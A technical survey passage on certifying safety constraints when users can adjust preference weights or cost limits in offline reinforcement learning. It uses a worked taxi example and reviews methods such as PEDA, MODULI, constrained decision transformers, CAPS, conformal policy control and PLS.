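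Every row of the table contains d_m, the smallest probability with which any state-action pair appears in the data. In the taxi log d_m is 0.01, because of style C. With the constants and logarithms set to 1, the error for all policies is about √(1/(10,000 × 0.01)) = 0.1, which is as large as the limit. This margin would apply even to style A, which has 9,000 records. Separate margins for each policy, corrected by a union bound, work much better here. Yin and colleagues name bounds that adapt to the policy as a direction for future work, and note that a union bound already gives one, with an extra factor of S.

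Some guarantees cover all preference weights only on average. In *Offline Multi-Objective Bandits*, Cheng, Lai and colleagues (2026) learn one model that can serve any weights. Their proof requires the log to cover the optimal policy for every weight setting, and the error bound grows in proportion to the worst coverage ratio. The bound applies to the average shortfall over randomly drawn weights. If the shortfall were 0.5 on one setting in a hundred and zero elsewhere, the average would be only 0.005, but a user looking for a weak spot could still find that setting.

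### One region for the model's parameters

The certifier can also bound a model's errors once and use that bound to derive a margin for each policy. The multi-objective version of SPIBB does something similar with the estimated values of b's actions. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (Latham and Moharrami, 2026) uses a confidence region for the parameters of a reward model, which gives a simple formula.

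In their problem, a language model answers prompts x from a known distribution d₀. Two groups of people, the main users and a protected group, compare pairs of answers. The aim is to maximize the main users' average reward minus a penalty for departing from a reference model, while keeping the protected group's average reward at or above a minimum J_min. This minimum is equivalent to an upper limit on expected cost, where cost is the negative of the protected group's reward.

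Latham and Moharrami assume that each reward is linear in known features φ(x, a), so r*(x, a) = θ*·φ(x, a). The probability that a person prefers one answer to another depends on the difference in reward. Fitting this model to N comparisons gives an estimate θ̂, and so an estimated reward r̂. For each comparison, let Δ be the difference between the two answers' features. The matrix V_N is the average of ΔΔᵀ, plus an optional small constant ν on the diagonal. It is large in directions where the compared answers differed a lot.

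With high probability over datasets, the true parameters lie in a region around the estimate:

‖θ̂ − θ*‖_V ≤ β_N, where ‖u‖_V = √(uᵀV_N u)

The certificate follows in three steps:

1. Because rewards are linear, E_π(r̂ − r*) = (θ̂ − θ*)·E_πφ, where E_πφ is the policy's average feature vector over prompts and answers.
2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the absolute value of this product is at most ‖θ̂ − θ*‖_V · √((E_πφ)ᵀ V_N⁻¹ (E_πφ)).
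3. Inside the region, therefore, |E_π(r̂ − r*)| ≤ β_N √((E_πφ)ᵀ V_N⁻¹ (E_πφ)).

Only the region depends on chance, and its definition doesn't involve any policy. The three steps are algebra that holds for every π, including one an engineer chose after studying the data. The user can therefore change the objective as often as they like without using up any more of δ.

The paper's conservative algorithm uses this by raising the minimum from J_min to J_min + ε₂, with a margin ε₂ large enough for every policy. It then searches for a Lagrange multiplier at which the protected group's estimated reward meets the raised minimum. If the true parameters are in the region, the group's true reward is then at least J_min. If the algorithm cannot certify that any policy meets the raised minimum, it stops and reports this. Changing the weights in the main objective requires a new multiplier but not a new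 region.

### How the margin depends on the data

The inverse matrix V_N⁻¹ widens the margin in directions with little data. The same formula applies to the taxi log if the certifier records harm directly and uses one feature per style. The diagonal of V_N then holds the logging shares 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. The square root in the formula is about 1.05 for A, 3.3 for B and 10 for C, so C's margin is three times as wide as B's.

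If the data lack a direction, only ν remains in that direction. Latham and Moharrami give a computable version of β_N that is at least 2G√ν, where G is an assumed cap on the length of θ*. Dividing by √ν gives a margin of at least 2G times the size of E_πφ in that direction. The cap alone implies this much, so the data add nothing, consistent with the two-worlds argument.

The linear assumption can remove a direction that should be there. With speed as the only feature, the interval for style C could narrow around 0.09, the same wrong harm rate as in the earlier linear model. Latham and Moharrami warn that fitting a linear model does not show that the true rewards are linear, and that the error from a wrong model may not shrink as the data grow.

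An absolute minimum such as J_min also requires a calibrated zero point, which comparisons alone cannot supply. The cost limit in HC-RLHF has the same problem. Latham and Moharrami point out that requiring an improvement over the reference model would avoid the need for a zero point. But this is a different constraint, and like safe policy improvement, it offers little protection if the starting policy is already bad.

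Even when the assumptions hold, the margin can be wide. For example, suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1, there are ten features, G = 1 and δ = 0.05, and 10,000 comparisons cover all directions as evenly as possible. A policy whose average feature vector has length 0.5 then gets a margin of about 0.7. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about half a million comparisons.

The paper's main experiment is even further from a usable certificate. It used about 74,000 comparisons of answers on safety and helpfulness, with safety as the objective and a required minimum for helpfulness. The average shortfall in helpfulness fell from 0.24 under the reference policy to 0.0006 on the training data and zero on the test data. These figures come from learned scores, which Latham and Moharrami say do not measure people's true welfare. The fitted parameter vector had a length of about 116. With G that large, a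 term in β_N that grows exponentially with G makes the computed margin far too wide to be useful.

### Changing the policy and changing the prompts

Latham and Moharrami state that their result is not a guarantee under distribution shift. The result still holds for every policy, even though a new policy changes the distribution of answers, because the formula accounts for that change through E_πφ, which the certifier recomputes for each policy. But the formula keeps the distribution of prompts, d₀, fixed.

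Suppose the protected group's average reward under a policy is 1 on ordinary prompts and 0 on risky ones, and the minimum is 0.9. If 5 per cent of prompts are risky, the average is 0.95 and the policy meets the minimum. If the share rises to 20 per cent, the average falls to 0.80, although neither the policy nor the reward model has changed. A certificate computed for the old mix therefore does not apply to the new one. A certifier who knew the new mix could recompute E_πφ and get a valid margin from the same region, provided the linear model also held for the new prompts.

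If the preference weights w also influence what users ask, as they might with HC-RLHF, changing w changes both the policy and the prompts, but the certificate covers the new policy only on the old prompts.

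## Policies that take weights or cost limits as an input: what tests show

A uniform certificate requires either a manageable set of policies or strong assumptions about the environment. Researchers working on adjustable systems have mostly taken a more practical approach. They train one neural network on the log, with the user's setting as an input, and then run it in a simulator at many settings. These runs are evidence only about the tasks and settings tested, whereas Multi-objective SPIBB has a guarantee that holds for every w.

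### Training one model to follow the weights

*Scaling Pareto-Efficient Decision Making Via Offline Multi-Objective RL* (Zhu, Dang and Grover, 2023) introduced a family of methods called Pareto-Efficient Decision Agents (PEDA). These methods need a log that records, for each episode, the weights its logging policy was pursuing. The network learns to imitate the logging policy by predicting its action from the current state, these weights and the returns that the rest of the episode earned on each objective. The weights and returns determine which behaviour the network imitates.

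At deployment, the network takes the user's weights and target returns as inputs and outputs an action. Setting every target to its maximum does not work, because no logged episode achieved that, so PEDA learns a second function that predicts achievable returns from the weights. At weights missing from the log, both the network and this function have to extrapolate, and the training data do not constrain their outputs.

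Zhu and colleagues also built D4MORL, a set of 1.8 million logged episodes from six simulated robot tasks, five with two objectives and one with three. For each episode, they drew weights at random and ran the trained policy that most closely matched them, from a large collection. In "expert" episodes the robot follows that policy exactly, while in "amateur" episodes they randomly disturbed its actions 65 per cent of the time.

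The tests of PEDA used only weights that the logging policies could serve. For example, the one-legged Hopper robot cannot run without leaving the ground, so the tests excluded a weight of 100 per cent on running and none on jumping. On the HalfCheetah robot, PEDA came within 1 per cent of the logging policies' hypervolume. Hypervolume is the volume of the region of possible returns that at least one of a model's policies matches or beats on every objective.

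Few real logs record the weights behind each decision. In *Policy-regularized Offline Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2024) estimate them by dividing each objective's return in an episode by the sum of the returns. In the taxi example, this gives a weight on speed of 0.18 for style A, 0.46 for B and 0.90 for C, each within the range where that style is best. With these estimates, only one logged trip in a hundred would be an example of a weight on speed above 2/3.

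Lin and colleagues' method maximizes the estimated weighted return minus a penalty for departing from the logged actions. However, actions chosen for one set of weights can be bad examples for another. On two D4MORL tasks, they used a simple form of the penalty to train one policy with all the weight on the first objective and another with all the weight on the second. When trained on the full log, the two policies earned very similar returns, and both did worse than the logging policies. Leaving out episodes whose weights were very different from a policy's own improved both policies.

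The right strength for the penalty also depends on the weights, so the method adjusts it after release, using a small number of trial runs. A hospital that wants a guarantee before it treats anyone cannot set the penalty this way.

### Weights that the data lack

The standard D4MORL data cover the weights well, so tests on them show little about how a policy handles weights missing from a log. In *MODULI*, Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2024) removed episodes to create gaps. Their "Shattered" datasets lack some weights in the middle of the range, and their "Narrow" datasets lack both ends. At the missing weights, a model that only imitated actions for given weights got very low returns that did not match the requested weights.

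Yuan and colleagues' own model, MODULI, is a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a plan through many small corrections. It takes the weights and target returns and produces a sequence of future states, and a second network finds the action that leads to the next state. When the weights were missing from the data, the basic version tended to produce a plan for the nearest weights in the data. Yuan and colleagues therefore trained an extra network on how plans change as the weights change. For missing weights, MODULI now starts from the nearest weights in the data and extends that trend. A certifier should be wary of this, because the linear model's estimate of a 0.09 harm rate for style C also came from extending a trend from styles A and B.

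They also measured how far the returns at missing weights were from a separate model's prediction of the best achievable returns. On expert data, MODULI came closer than MORvS, a strong version of PEDA, on 10 of 12 datasets. One exception was the Hopper task with both ends missing, where MODULI had the higher hypervolume (2.04 against 1.98, in tens of millions) but a much larger deviation at the missing weights (2.42 against 1.37, in thousands).

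A newer model shows the same conflict between measures. *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a generative model that accepts weights as numbers or as phrases such as "run economically". The first stage of training used the 70 per cent of the data left after creating gaps, and the second used only the best episodes from that 70 per cent. The finished model beat MODULI in hypervolume on 11 of 12 expert datasets.

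Yang and colleagues also measured alignment, which compares the direction of the returns achieved with that of a reference solution for the same weights. A score of 1 means the same direction and 0.5 means a right angle. At weights held out of training, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.99 on five robot tasks but only 0.54 on Hopper. The next table gives Hopper's results over the whole range of weights, with expert data that had gaps in the middle.

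| Model | Hypervolume (tens of millions) | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| MODULI | 2.07 | 0.43 |
| Foundation Pareto Flow Policy, first stage | 2.01 | 0.92 |
| Foundation Pareto Flow Policy, both stages | 2.08 | 0.56 |

The second stage produced the highest hypervolume in the table, but the model followed the requested weights much less closely. Another 1,000 training steps on data from the missing region raised alignment there only from 0.54 to 0.60.

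### What hypervolume and expected utility leave out

Hypervolume depends on which returns a model can reach, but not on which setting produces each return. In the taxi example, styles A, B and C together have a hypervolume of 0.49, measured from zero speed and zero comfort. A car that drove in style C when the rider asked for comfort, and in style A when the rider asked for speed, would have the same hypervolume.

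Expected utility, the average weighted score over randomly drawn weights, would detect this swap, but neither it nor hypervolume detects a broken limit. Removing style C, which harms 15 per cent of passengers, would lower hypervolume from 0.49 to 0.46 and expected utility from 0.733 to 0.683. A developer using either measure to choose between the two cars would therefore pick the one with style C, which breaks the limit. Treating safety as a third objective would not fix hypervolume, because adding a policy never lowers that measure.

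Training can also narrow the range of weights that a model serves well. Bonin, Strickland and Durand (2026), in *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, studied this in online training, where a model gathers its own data as it learns. To get more training examples from the same data, some developers relabel episodes, replacing the weights requested with the trade-off that the model achieved. Across four algorithms and nine tasks, relabeling lowered expected utility in 19 of the 36 combinations, raised it in one and had no clear effect in the other 16.

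In the combinations that got worse, the model scored below 90 per cent of its normal level on an average of 69 per cent of the weights. Bonin and colleagues call this preference coverage collapse. "Coverage" here means the weights that a model serves well, not the situations and actions in a log. Mixing one quarter achieved weights with three quarters requested weights cut that 69 per cent to 6 per cent.

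Another flaw in the usual replacement method is that it sets negative returns to zero before turning them into weights. This matters for safety because a return that is purely a cost is always negative, so its new weight is zero. The study does not show that either problem occurs with fixed logs, but anyone who infers weights from logged returns could make the same mistake with costs.

### Asking for a cost

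Other models take a cost limit as an input. The constrained decision transformer (CDT), which Zuxin Liu and colleagues introduced in 2023, receives the recent states and actions, along with a target return and a target cost for the rest of the episode, and outputs an action. After each step, the software subtracts that step's reward and cost from the two targets. CDT learns by imitation, as PEDA does, from logged episodes labelled with the returns and costs that followed each step.

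The target cost therefore describes which episodes to imitate, which is different from setting a limit. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, work out what CDT would do with unlimited data and an ideal network:

π(a|s) = b(a|s) · P(F | s, a) / P(F | s)

Here F is the target return and cost, and P(F | s, a) is the probability, under the logging policy, that an episode starting with action a in state s ends with exactly those values.

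Suppose a taxi rider asks for a speed score of 0.9 and a cost of 0. The only logged trips with that speed are the hundred in style C, of which about 85 were harmless. Only those harmless trips match both targets, so CDT drives in style C every time. It harms 15 per cent of passengers because the trips it imitates were harmless by chance. If the log had no trips in style C, P(F | s) would be 0 and the formula would be undefined, but a real network would still output some action.

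Bai and colleagues prove a bound on the gap between the target and the result, of order

ε(1/α_F + 2)H²

where α_F is the probability that a logged episode meets both targets, ε is the largest chance that a step turns out differently from its usual outcome, and H is the number of steps. For this rider, α_F is 0.0085, ε is 0.15 and H is 1. The bound is then about 18 times an unspecified constant, although a harm rate cannot exceed 1. The published inequality for cost also limits only how far the cost can fall below its target. A certifier needs a limit on how far the cost can rise above it. A similar argument should provide one, but it would probably depend on α_F and ε in the same way.

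The paper's own method, RCDT, takes the same inputs as CDT but trains differently. It gives more weight to logged episodes with high returns and low costs, favours actions with high estimated value, and uses a Lagrange multiplier to penalize estimated cost. Training adjusts the multiplier using one fixed reference cost, so entering a different limit later does not change the multiplier's effect on the network.

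Bai and colleagues tested RCDT on DSRL, a public benchmark with logged data from simulated robots, drones and cars. They trained a model for each task with five random seeds and ran it at three cost limits. RCDT's average cost was within the limit on 29 of 34 tasks, compared with 23 for CDT, and its average reward was higher in all three groups of tasks. TraC, which trains a separate model for each limit, met the limit on 30 tasks but had lower reward.

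### Switching between policies

Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2024), in *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, leave the limit out of training. In its basic form, their method, CAPS, learns two policies from the log, one that maximizes reward and one that minimizes cost. It also learns Q_r(s, a), an estimate of the reward still to come, and Q_c(s, a), an estimate of the cost still to come if the lowest-cost policy takes over after action a. The user enters a limit τ, and at every step CAPS does the following:

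1. Find the action that each policy would take.
2. Keep the actions for which the cost so far plus Q_c(s, a) is at most τ.
3. Of these, take the one with the highest Q_r(s, a). If there are none, take the action with the lowest Q_c(s, a).

Chemingui and colleagues prove that if Q_c is exactly right and the limit τ is achievable from the start, the expected total cost is at most τ + Tε. T is the number of steps, and ε is the most that chance can change the lowest achievable future cost in one step. In an environment without randomness, ε is 0. With 200 steps, ε = 0.1 and a limit of 20, the bound is 40, twice the limit.

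The proof works for any Q_r, so this guarantee would still hold after a change of preference weights. But the guarantee requires a perfect cost estimate, which a log cannot provide for actions it lacks. If the taxi log lacked style C and the company relied on the linear model, CAPS would let the car drive in style C at w = 0.9, the same mistake as Le and colleagues' algorithm. The CAPS experiments used one reward per task, so they did not test a change of weights.

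On 38 DSRL tasks, the better of two versions of CAPS was safe on 34, compared with 19 for CDT. A task counted as safe if its cost divided by the limit averaged at most 1 over three limits, three random seeds and 20 episodes. CAPS was safe on fewer tasks when each limit was counted separately. The limits in brackets apply to the Safety-Gymnasium tasks.

| Cost limit | Tasks where CAPS was safe | Tasks where CDT was safe |
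|---|---|---|
| 5 (10) | 18 | 11 |
| 10 (20) | 28 | 16 |
| 20 (40) | 33 | 20 |
| 40 (80) | 33 | 25 |

The figure of 34 combines results at the limits in the last three rows, so a low cost at a loose limit can offset a violation at a strict one. CAPS was safe on only 28 tasks at the strictest of these limits, and on fewer than half of the tasks at half that limit. Chemingui and colleagues point out that the benchmark's designers intended higher limits, but a user who can enter any limit may well enter a low one.

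### How much an average cost can show

Averaging over episodes also hides single failures, and 20 episodes are too few to rule out rare accidents. A model with no accidents in 20 episodes could still have a true accident rate as high as 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

These verdicts are also based on comparing an average directly with the limit, without a margin for sampling error. Nine of the 29 tasks on which RCDT passed had average costs between 95% and 99% of the limit. The averages can vary a lot between studies. On a simulated driving task with medium difficulty and dense traffic, CDT had an average cost of 0.29 in the CAPS paper and 2.51 in the RCDT paper, although both papers used the same three limits.

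### Giving safety extra weight

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *An Offline Adaptation Framework for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, come closer to testing weights and limits together. The user supplies a few examples of the desired behaviour, in some tests as few as 16 recorded steps, instead of entering weights or limits. The method, PDOA, starts from a model that can follow many weights and estimates which weights best explain the examples. It treats costs as extra objectives, so a weight on safety acts like a Lagrange multiplier.

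The estimate for each weight is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. For ordinary objectives PDOA uses the mean. For safety it deliberately uses a higher value, the average of the top share α of the distribution:

μ + σ · φ(z)/α, where z = Φ⁻¹(1 − α)

Here φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With α = 0.1, this adds about 1.75 standard deviations. If the estimated weight on safety is 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.05, PDOA uses about 0.49 and then rescales all the weights to sum to 1. More examples reduce σ, so PDOA adds less.

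This margin allows for uncertainty about what the user wants, but not about how much harm a policy does. If the log is misleading about style C, putting more weight on safety may not keep the car from using it.

Lin and colleagues' main test of constraints added a speed limit to simulated robots with two other objectives. They tested preference weights in steps of 0.1 at each of six cost limits and reported the highest cost over all weights for each limit. A certifier learns more from this maximum than from an average over weights. PDOA had few violations, though not zero, and came close to the best results found by searching all weights directly. On simpler tasks, a more cautious choice of α reduced violations and eventually eliminated them. But the cost at each setting was an average over only five episodes, and the test did not include weights outside the range of the data.

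### Certifying at one setting and measuring at others

None of these studies certifies a constraint at one setting of the weights and then measures violations at others. The D4MORL tests change the weights but have no cost limit, while the DSRL tests change the limit but have only one reward. The tests on robots with speed limits have both weights and a limit, but no certificate. All the tests simulate robots, drones and vehicles, so they provide no direct evidence about a language model whose users can set the weights on helpfulness and safety.

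A suitable experiment is easy to describe:

1. Choose a simulated task with several rewards and a separate cost, such as one of the robots with a speed limit, and a logging policy with known action probabilities.
2. Generate 1,000 independent logs and split each in two. Use one part to train a model that takes the weights as an input.
3. On the other part, test the model at a single setting w, using a bound that is valid for δ = 0.05. Issue a certificate if it passes.
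4. Run each certified model in the simulator at many settings, including some that the log hardly covers, for long enough to measure its true cost accurately.
5. For each setting, count the certified models whose true cost is above the limit.

At w itself, the count should be no more than about 50. With 1,000 logs, the standard error is about 0.7 percentage points, small enough to distinguish error rates of 5 and 10 per cent. At other settings, the certificate puts no limit on the count. In the taxi example, a certifier who tested the car at w = 0.2 would certify style A almost every time. The count would be 0 at w = 0.5, where the car drives in style B, and close to 1,000 at w = 0.9, where it drives in style C.

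The researchers could also compute the average importance weight and the effective sample size at each new setting, to see whether these would have warned a certifier. They could then repeat step 3 with a bound that holds for all the settings at once, to see how many models fail this stricter test and so how much freedom users lose for the added protection.

For a language model, the weights would apply to helpfulness and safety, and human ratings of a random sample of the model's answers at each setting would replace the simulator's costs.

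## Keeping a guarantee when a user asks for an uncertified setting

Suppose a taxi rider sets the control to w = 0.9, where style C scores best but the company has no certificate for C. The car still needs a driving style. The remedies below work best as steps of one procedure. The early steps need only the existing log, while the later ones need new trips with real passengers.

### Finding the certified settings

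The company should start by listing the policies that the control can produce and testing each one. A setting is certified if the policy it leads to passes. The previous sections paid for several tests with a union bound, but a fixed order of testing can avoid that cost:

1. Before looking at the test records, list the policies, starting with those expected to be safest.
2. Test them in that order, each at the full δ.
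3. Stop at the first failure, and certify only the policies before it.

Testing stops at the first failure, so a false certificate can occur only if the first unsafe policy on the list passes its test. This happens for at most a share δ of datasets, so the chance of issuing any false certificate is at most δ. A badly chosen order can leave safe policies uncertified, but it doesn't make the certificates that are issued less reliable.

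In the taxi example, the order is A, B, C. Style A almost always passes. Style B then passes in about 81 per cent of datasets, compared with 59 per cent under the union bound for three styles, and C fails. The company can therefore usually certify every setting up to 2/3.

With a weighted sum and a finite list of policies, it is easy to compute the borders between the regions of weights where each policy is best. A policy is best wherever its score is at least as high as every other policy's, and each comparison is a linear inequality in the weights. These inequalities define an interval for two objectives and a polygon for three. A neural network that takes the weights as an input may produce a different policy at every setting, so its developer would have to replace the continuous control with a few fixed settings and test those.

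For a request outside the certified range, the system can use whichever certified policy scores best at the requested weights. At w = 0.9 this is style B, which scores 0.61, compared with 0.27 for A. That is about 0.09 below the best policy the limit allows. Choosing among the certified policies uses no more of δ, because their certificates hold simultaneously. If none of them is acceptable, the system has to refuse the request, which is safe only if whatever is already in use is safe.

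Changing the setting during a trip can void the guarantee, because each certificate covers one policy followed from start to finish. If a passenger switches from one certified policy to another halfway, the car follows a combination that nobody has tested. The simplest solution is to apply the new setting from the next trip. The guarantee can also fail if passengers choose style B mostly when they are late or the roads are bad, because B's certificate assumes the mix of trips in the log.

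### Moving part of the way

The rider at w = 0.9 can have a little more speed than style B offers. If the car drives in style C on a share q of trips and in style B on the rest, the score is 0.61 + 0.21q and the true chance of harm is 0.06 + 0.09q.

At q = 0.10, the importance weight is 0.90/0.09 = 10 for a logged trip in style B and 0.10/0.01 = 10 for one in C. A typical log has 54 harmful trips in B and 15 in C, or 69 in all. With ln(2/0.05) = 3.69, the empirical Bernstein bound is the sum of the estimate and two margins:

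- estimate: 69 × 10/10,000 = 0.069
- sample variance: 69 × 10²/10,000 − 0.069² ≈ 0.685
- first margin: √(2 × 0.685 × 3.69/10,000) ≈ 0.0225
- second margin: 7 × 10 × 3.69/(3 × 9,999) ≈ 0.0086
- upper bound: 0.069 + 0.0225 + 0.0086 ≈ 0.100

The score is about 0.63, compared with 0.61 for B alone and 0.70 for the true constrained optimum. The bound is only slightly higher than B's 0.092 because b uses B and C in these proportions whenever it isn't driving in style A.

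Choosing the share from the same log means testing many policies, so it needs a correction. With 21 shares from 0 to 20 per cent, a union bound raises even pure B's expected bound to 0.107, so no share would be certified on a typical log. The fixed order works much better. After B, the certifier tests a share of 1 per cent, then 2 per cent, and so on until one fails. On a typical log, this search ends at about 9 per cent.

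Mixing works only if the log covers the riskier policy, and it limits the average risk, not the risk on a trip in style C.

### Capping the departure from a safe policy

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, let the data decide how far to move. They start from a safe policy, whose expected cost is within the limit, and an optimized policy π, whose cost may not be. With b as the safe policy, they define a capped policy for each number β:

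π_β(a|s) ∝ min(π(a|s), β·b(a|s))

A very small β gives b and a very large one gives π. The method chooses β and applies it as follows:

1. Start with the smallest cap and raise it gradually.
2. At each cap, reweight the costs recorded under b to estimate the capped policy's cost. Include one imaginary record with the largest possible weight and the worst possible cost.
3. Stop when this estimate first exceeds τ, and keep the last cap that passed.
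4. For each decision, draw an action from π and accept it with probability min(1, β·b(a|s)/π(a|s)). After a rejection, draw again.

The last step is called rejection sampling. The accepted actions follow π_β exactly, and the system never has to add up probabilities over all possible actions, which would be impossible for a language model's answers. This takes extra computation, since many draws may be rejected. Drawing from b is more efficient when β is small.

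The theorem limits the expected cost of the next decision to

τ + max(τ, c_max − τ) · ε

where c_max is the largest possible cost and ε measures how much the chosen cap changes, in relative terms, when one calibration record is replaced by another. With costs between 0 and 1, τ = 0.10 and ε = 0.01, the limit on expected cost is 0.109.

This expectation is over the calibration data as well as the next case, so the guarantee differs from a certificate with a stated δ. In the taxi example, suppose π follows b on 10 per cent of trips and otherwise drives in style C, and that logs differ only in how many of their 100 style C trips were harmful. With 15 harmful trips, the method lets the car use C on about 56 per cent of trips, and the true chance of harm is 0.095. With 10 harmful trips, the car can use C on about 89 per cent of trips, and the chance of harm is 0.137. The chance of harm averaged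 over all logs is about 0.099, which is within the limit, but the chosen policy exceeds the limit in about 46 per cent of logs.

A certifier could get a conventional certificate by setting a much lower target. If the chance of harm averages at most 0.005 over logs, it can exceed 0.10 in at most 5 per cent of them. But b harms 2.5 per cent of passengers, so it would miss that target and not qualify as the safe policy.

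The capped policy is also not very good for this rider. In the typical log it scores 0.59 at w = 0.9, slightly less than style B alone, because most trips not in style C are in style A. Prinster and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is weaker. In their view, the method's main advantage over a Seldonian test is that it can make an unsafe model usable, whereas the test could only reject it.

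The theorem assumes that the safe policy is safe, that the situations the system encounters do not change, and that both policies give every action a positive probability that the system can calculate. It also requires exact weights, which take too much computation, so the experiments used approximations. Each new setting of the preference weights gives a new π and needs a new calibration. The theorem does not cover a user who compares many settings and picks the one with the loosest cap.

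Prinster and colleagues report three main experiments:

- **Medical answers.** The system removed doubtful claims from answers written by GPT-3.5-Turbo. The share of false claims among those left stayed at or below every target, and the system kept at least as many true claims as the alternatives did. This tested a related method that sets a filter instead of capping a policy.
- **Choosing training data.** A model chose which records to learn from in three datasets, with some records ruled out as infeasible. The method kept the rate of infeasible choices at the target of 0.2, and in some cases the model's predictions were better than without the cap.
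- **Designing sequences.** A small language model proposed sequences in an artificial version of a biological design problem. Without the cap, over 80 per cent of its proposals soon became infeasible. The method kept this rate under control, and with targets above 0.6 it found slightly better sequences, probably because it wasted fewer attempts.

These results show that the method can work with approximate weights, but failure rates of 20 or 60 per cent are far higher than a hospital or car maker could accept.

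### Trying new settings after release

If the log has too little data to support any of these steps, the company can release the system at a cautious setting and extend the range by trial. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called Provably Lifetime Safe RL (PLS). PLS starts with a constrained decision transformer, the model described earlier that takes a target return and a target cost as inputs. The real cost often differs from the target, and PLS learns by how much.

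Let z be the pair of targets and J(π_z) the return and cost that the model actually achieves. The first theorem states that

J(π_z) ≈ z + (H²/√n) · F(z)

where H is the number of steps per episode and n the number of logged episodes. F is a random function drawn from a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions whose values at nearby points are usually similar. A trial at one setting therefore gives information about its neighbours. The approximation is off by a bias term, plus an error that shrinks faster than 1/√n.

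The bias is small only under strong assumptions. Each action must lead to nearly the same next state, reward and cost every time. This method also depends on coverage, since the log must contain episodes that came close to the target pair, and the bias grows as such episodes become rarer.

After training the model on the log, PLS works as follows:

1. Begin with low targets that are known to be safe.
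2. Run some episodes at one setting, record the average return and cost, and update the Gaussian process.
3. Use the process to compute an upper bound on cost, and add settings to the safe set if this bound, plus an allowance for their distance from a setting already in the set, is within the limit.
4. Within the safe set, next try the most uncertain setting that might enlarge it.
5. Once the uncertainty is low enough, look for the safe setting with the highest return.

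Under the safety theorem, the probability that every setting tried meets the limit is at least 1 − Δ. This guarantee relies on wide bounds. At round j, with |Z| candidate settings, the upper bound lies √(2 ln(|Z|j²π²/(6Δ))) standard deviations above the mean, where π is the number 3.14159. With 400 candidates and Δ = 0.05, the bound at round 10 is about 5.3 standard deviations above the mean. The theorem assumes that the Gaussian process describes the costs correctly and that cost changes by a limited amount per unit of distance between settings.

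Wachi and colleagues tested seven methods on nine simulated robot tasks, and only PLS kept its average cost within the limit on every task, at both limits tested. The most informative comparison is with a plain CDT, which has the same design but sets its target cost equal to the limit. The table shows four of the tasks, where a cost of 1 is exactly at the limit.

| Task | CDT reward | CDT cost | PLS reward | PLS cost |
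|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant-Circle | 0.47 | 2.23 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| Drone-Circle | 0.60 | 1.12 | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| Ant-Run | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Hopper-Velocity | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.83 | 0.42 |

On the first two tasks PLS corrected a violation, and on the other two it achieved more reward than the plain model.

The experiments departed from the theorem by setting the allowance for distance to zero. Taken literally, the published rule would then add every candidate to the safe set as soon as one was safe, so the software presumably used the upper bound at each candidate instead. A few trials exceeded the limit. Wachi and colleagues attribute this to the guarantee being probabilistic and to the difficulty of fitting an accurate Gaussian process.

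PLS adjusts target returns and costs, not preference weights. A similar search could run over the weights, but the taxi example would violate its assumptions. The chance of harm jumps at w = 2/3, so safe trials at 0.64, 0.65 and 0.66 would wrongly suggest that 0.67 is safe. Harm is also largely random, which violates the assumption of near-determinism. PLS ran 20 episodes per trial, but 20 taxi trips are too few to reliably distinguish a 10 per cent harm rate from a 15 per cent one. The company could smooth the policy with an entropy bonus and run hundreds of trips per setting, but real passengers would bear the risk.

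### Collecting the missing data

People planning to collect more data can use the existing log to decide how much risk to take. Zhu and Kveton show that confidence intervals from earlier data allow more exploration, because a safety rule no longer has to hold for every conceivable reward. Their rule protects reward, but the idea also works for a limit on harm.

In the taxi example, the typical upper bounds for A, B and C, corrected for three policies, are 0.026, 0.098 and 0.38. Suppose the company drives the next 10,000 trips 60 per cent in style A, 25 per cent in B and 15 per cent in C. The upper bound on the average chance of harm is

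0.60 × 0.026 + 0.25 × 0.098 + 0.15 × 0.38 ≈ 0.097

which is within the limit. With the new records, the expected bound for a mixture of B and C stays within 0.10 up to a share of about 28 per cent in style C, instead of 10. The rider's score at w = 0.9 rises from 0.63 to about 0.67. But the true chance of harm during the collection is about 5 per cent, twice that of b, so roughly 245 more passengers come to harm than if the company had kept using b. Whether that is acceptable is not a statistical question.

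The protection a safety budget gives depends on which policy it is measured against. Chen, Liu and Zhang (2024), in *Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation with Safety Constraint for Reinforcement Learning*, seek the data-collecting policy that most precisely estimates a target policy's return. They require its expected cost to be at most 1 + ε times the target policy's own. With ε = 0, collecting the data is no more dangerous than running the target policy, and they prove that the estimate is at least as precise. If the target is style C, this budget gives no protection, because it allows a harm rate of 15 per cent. They chose a relative limit because a fixed one may be impossible to meet. *SaVeR* (2024) instead keeps the expected return during collection close to that of a baseline policy.

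*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to what an adjustable system needs. Its algorithm, PF-CSTRL, explores before any user chooses preference weights. It then computes a policy, without further trials, for whatever weights a user enters. With high probability, every policy it runs or returns meets the cost limits. After T exploration episodes and K rounds of planning, the shortfall from the best safe policy is of order 1/√T + 1/√K.

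Instead of a weighted sum, it minimizes

μ ln Σ_i exp(w_i(V_i* + ι − V_i(π))/μ)

where V_i(π) is the policy's return on objective i, V_i* is the best return that any safe policy achieves on it, and μ and ι are small positive constants. With a weighted sum, mixtures of policies are best only at ties. With this score, every safe Pareto-optimal policy, including every such mixture, is best for some positive weights.

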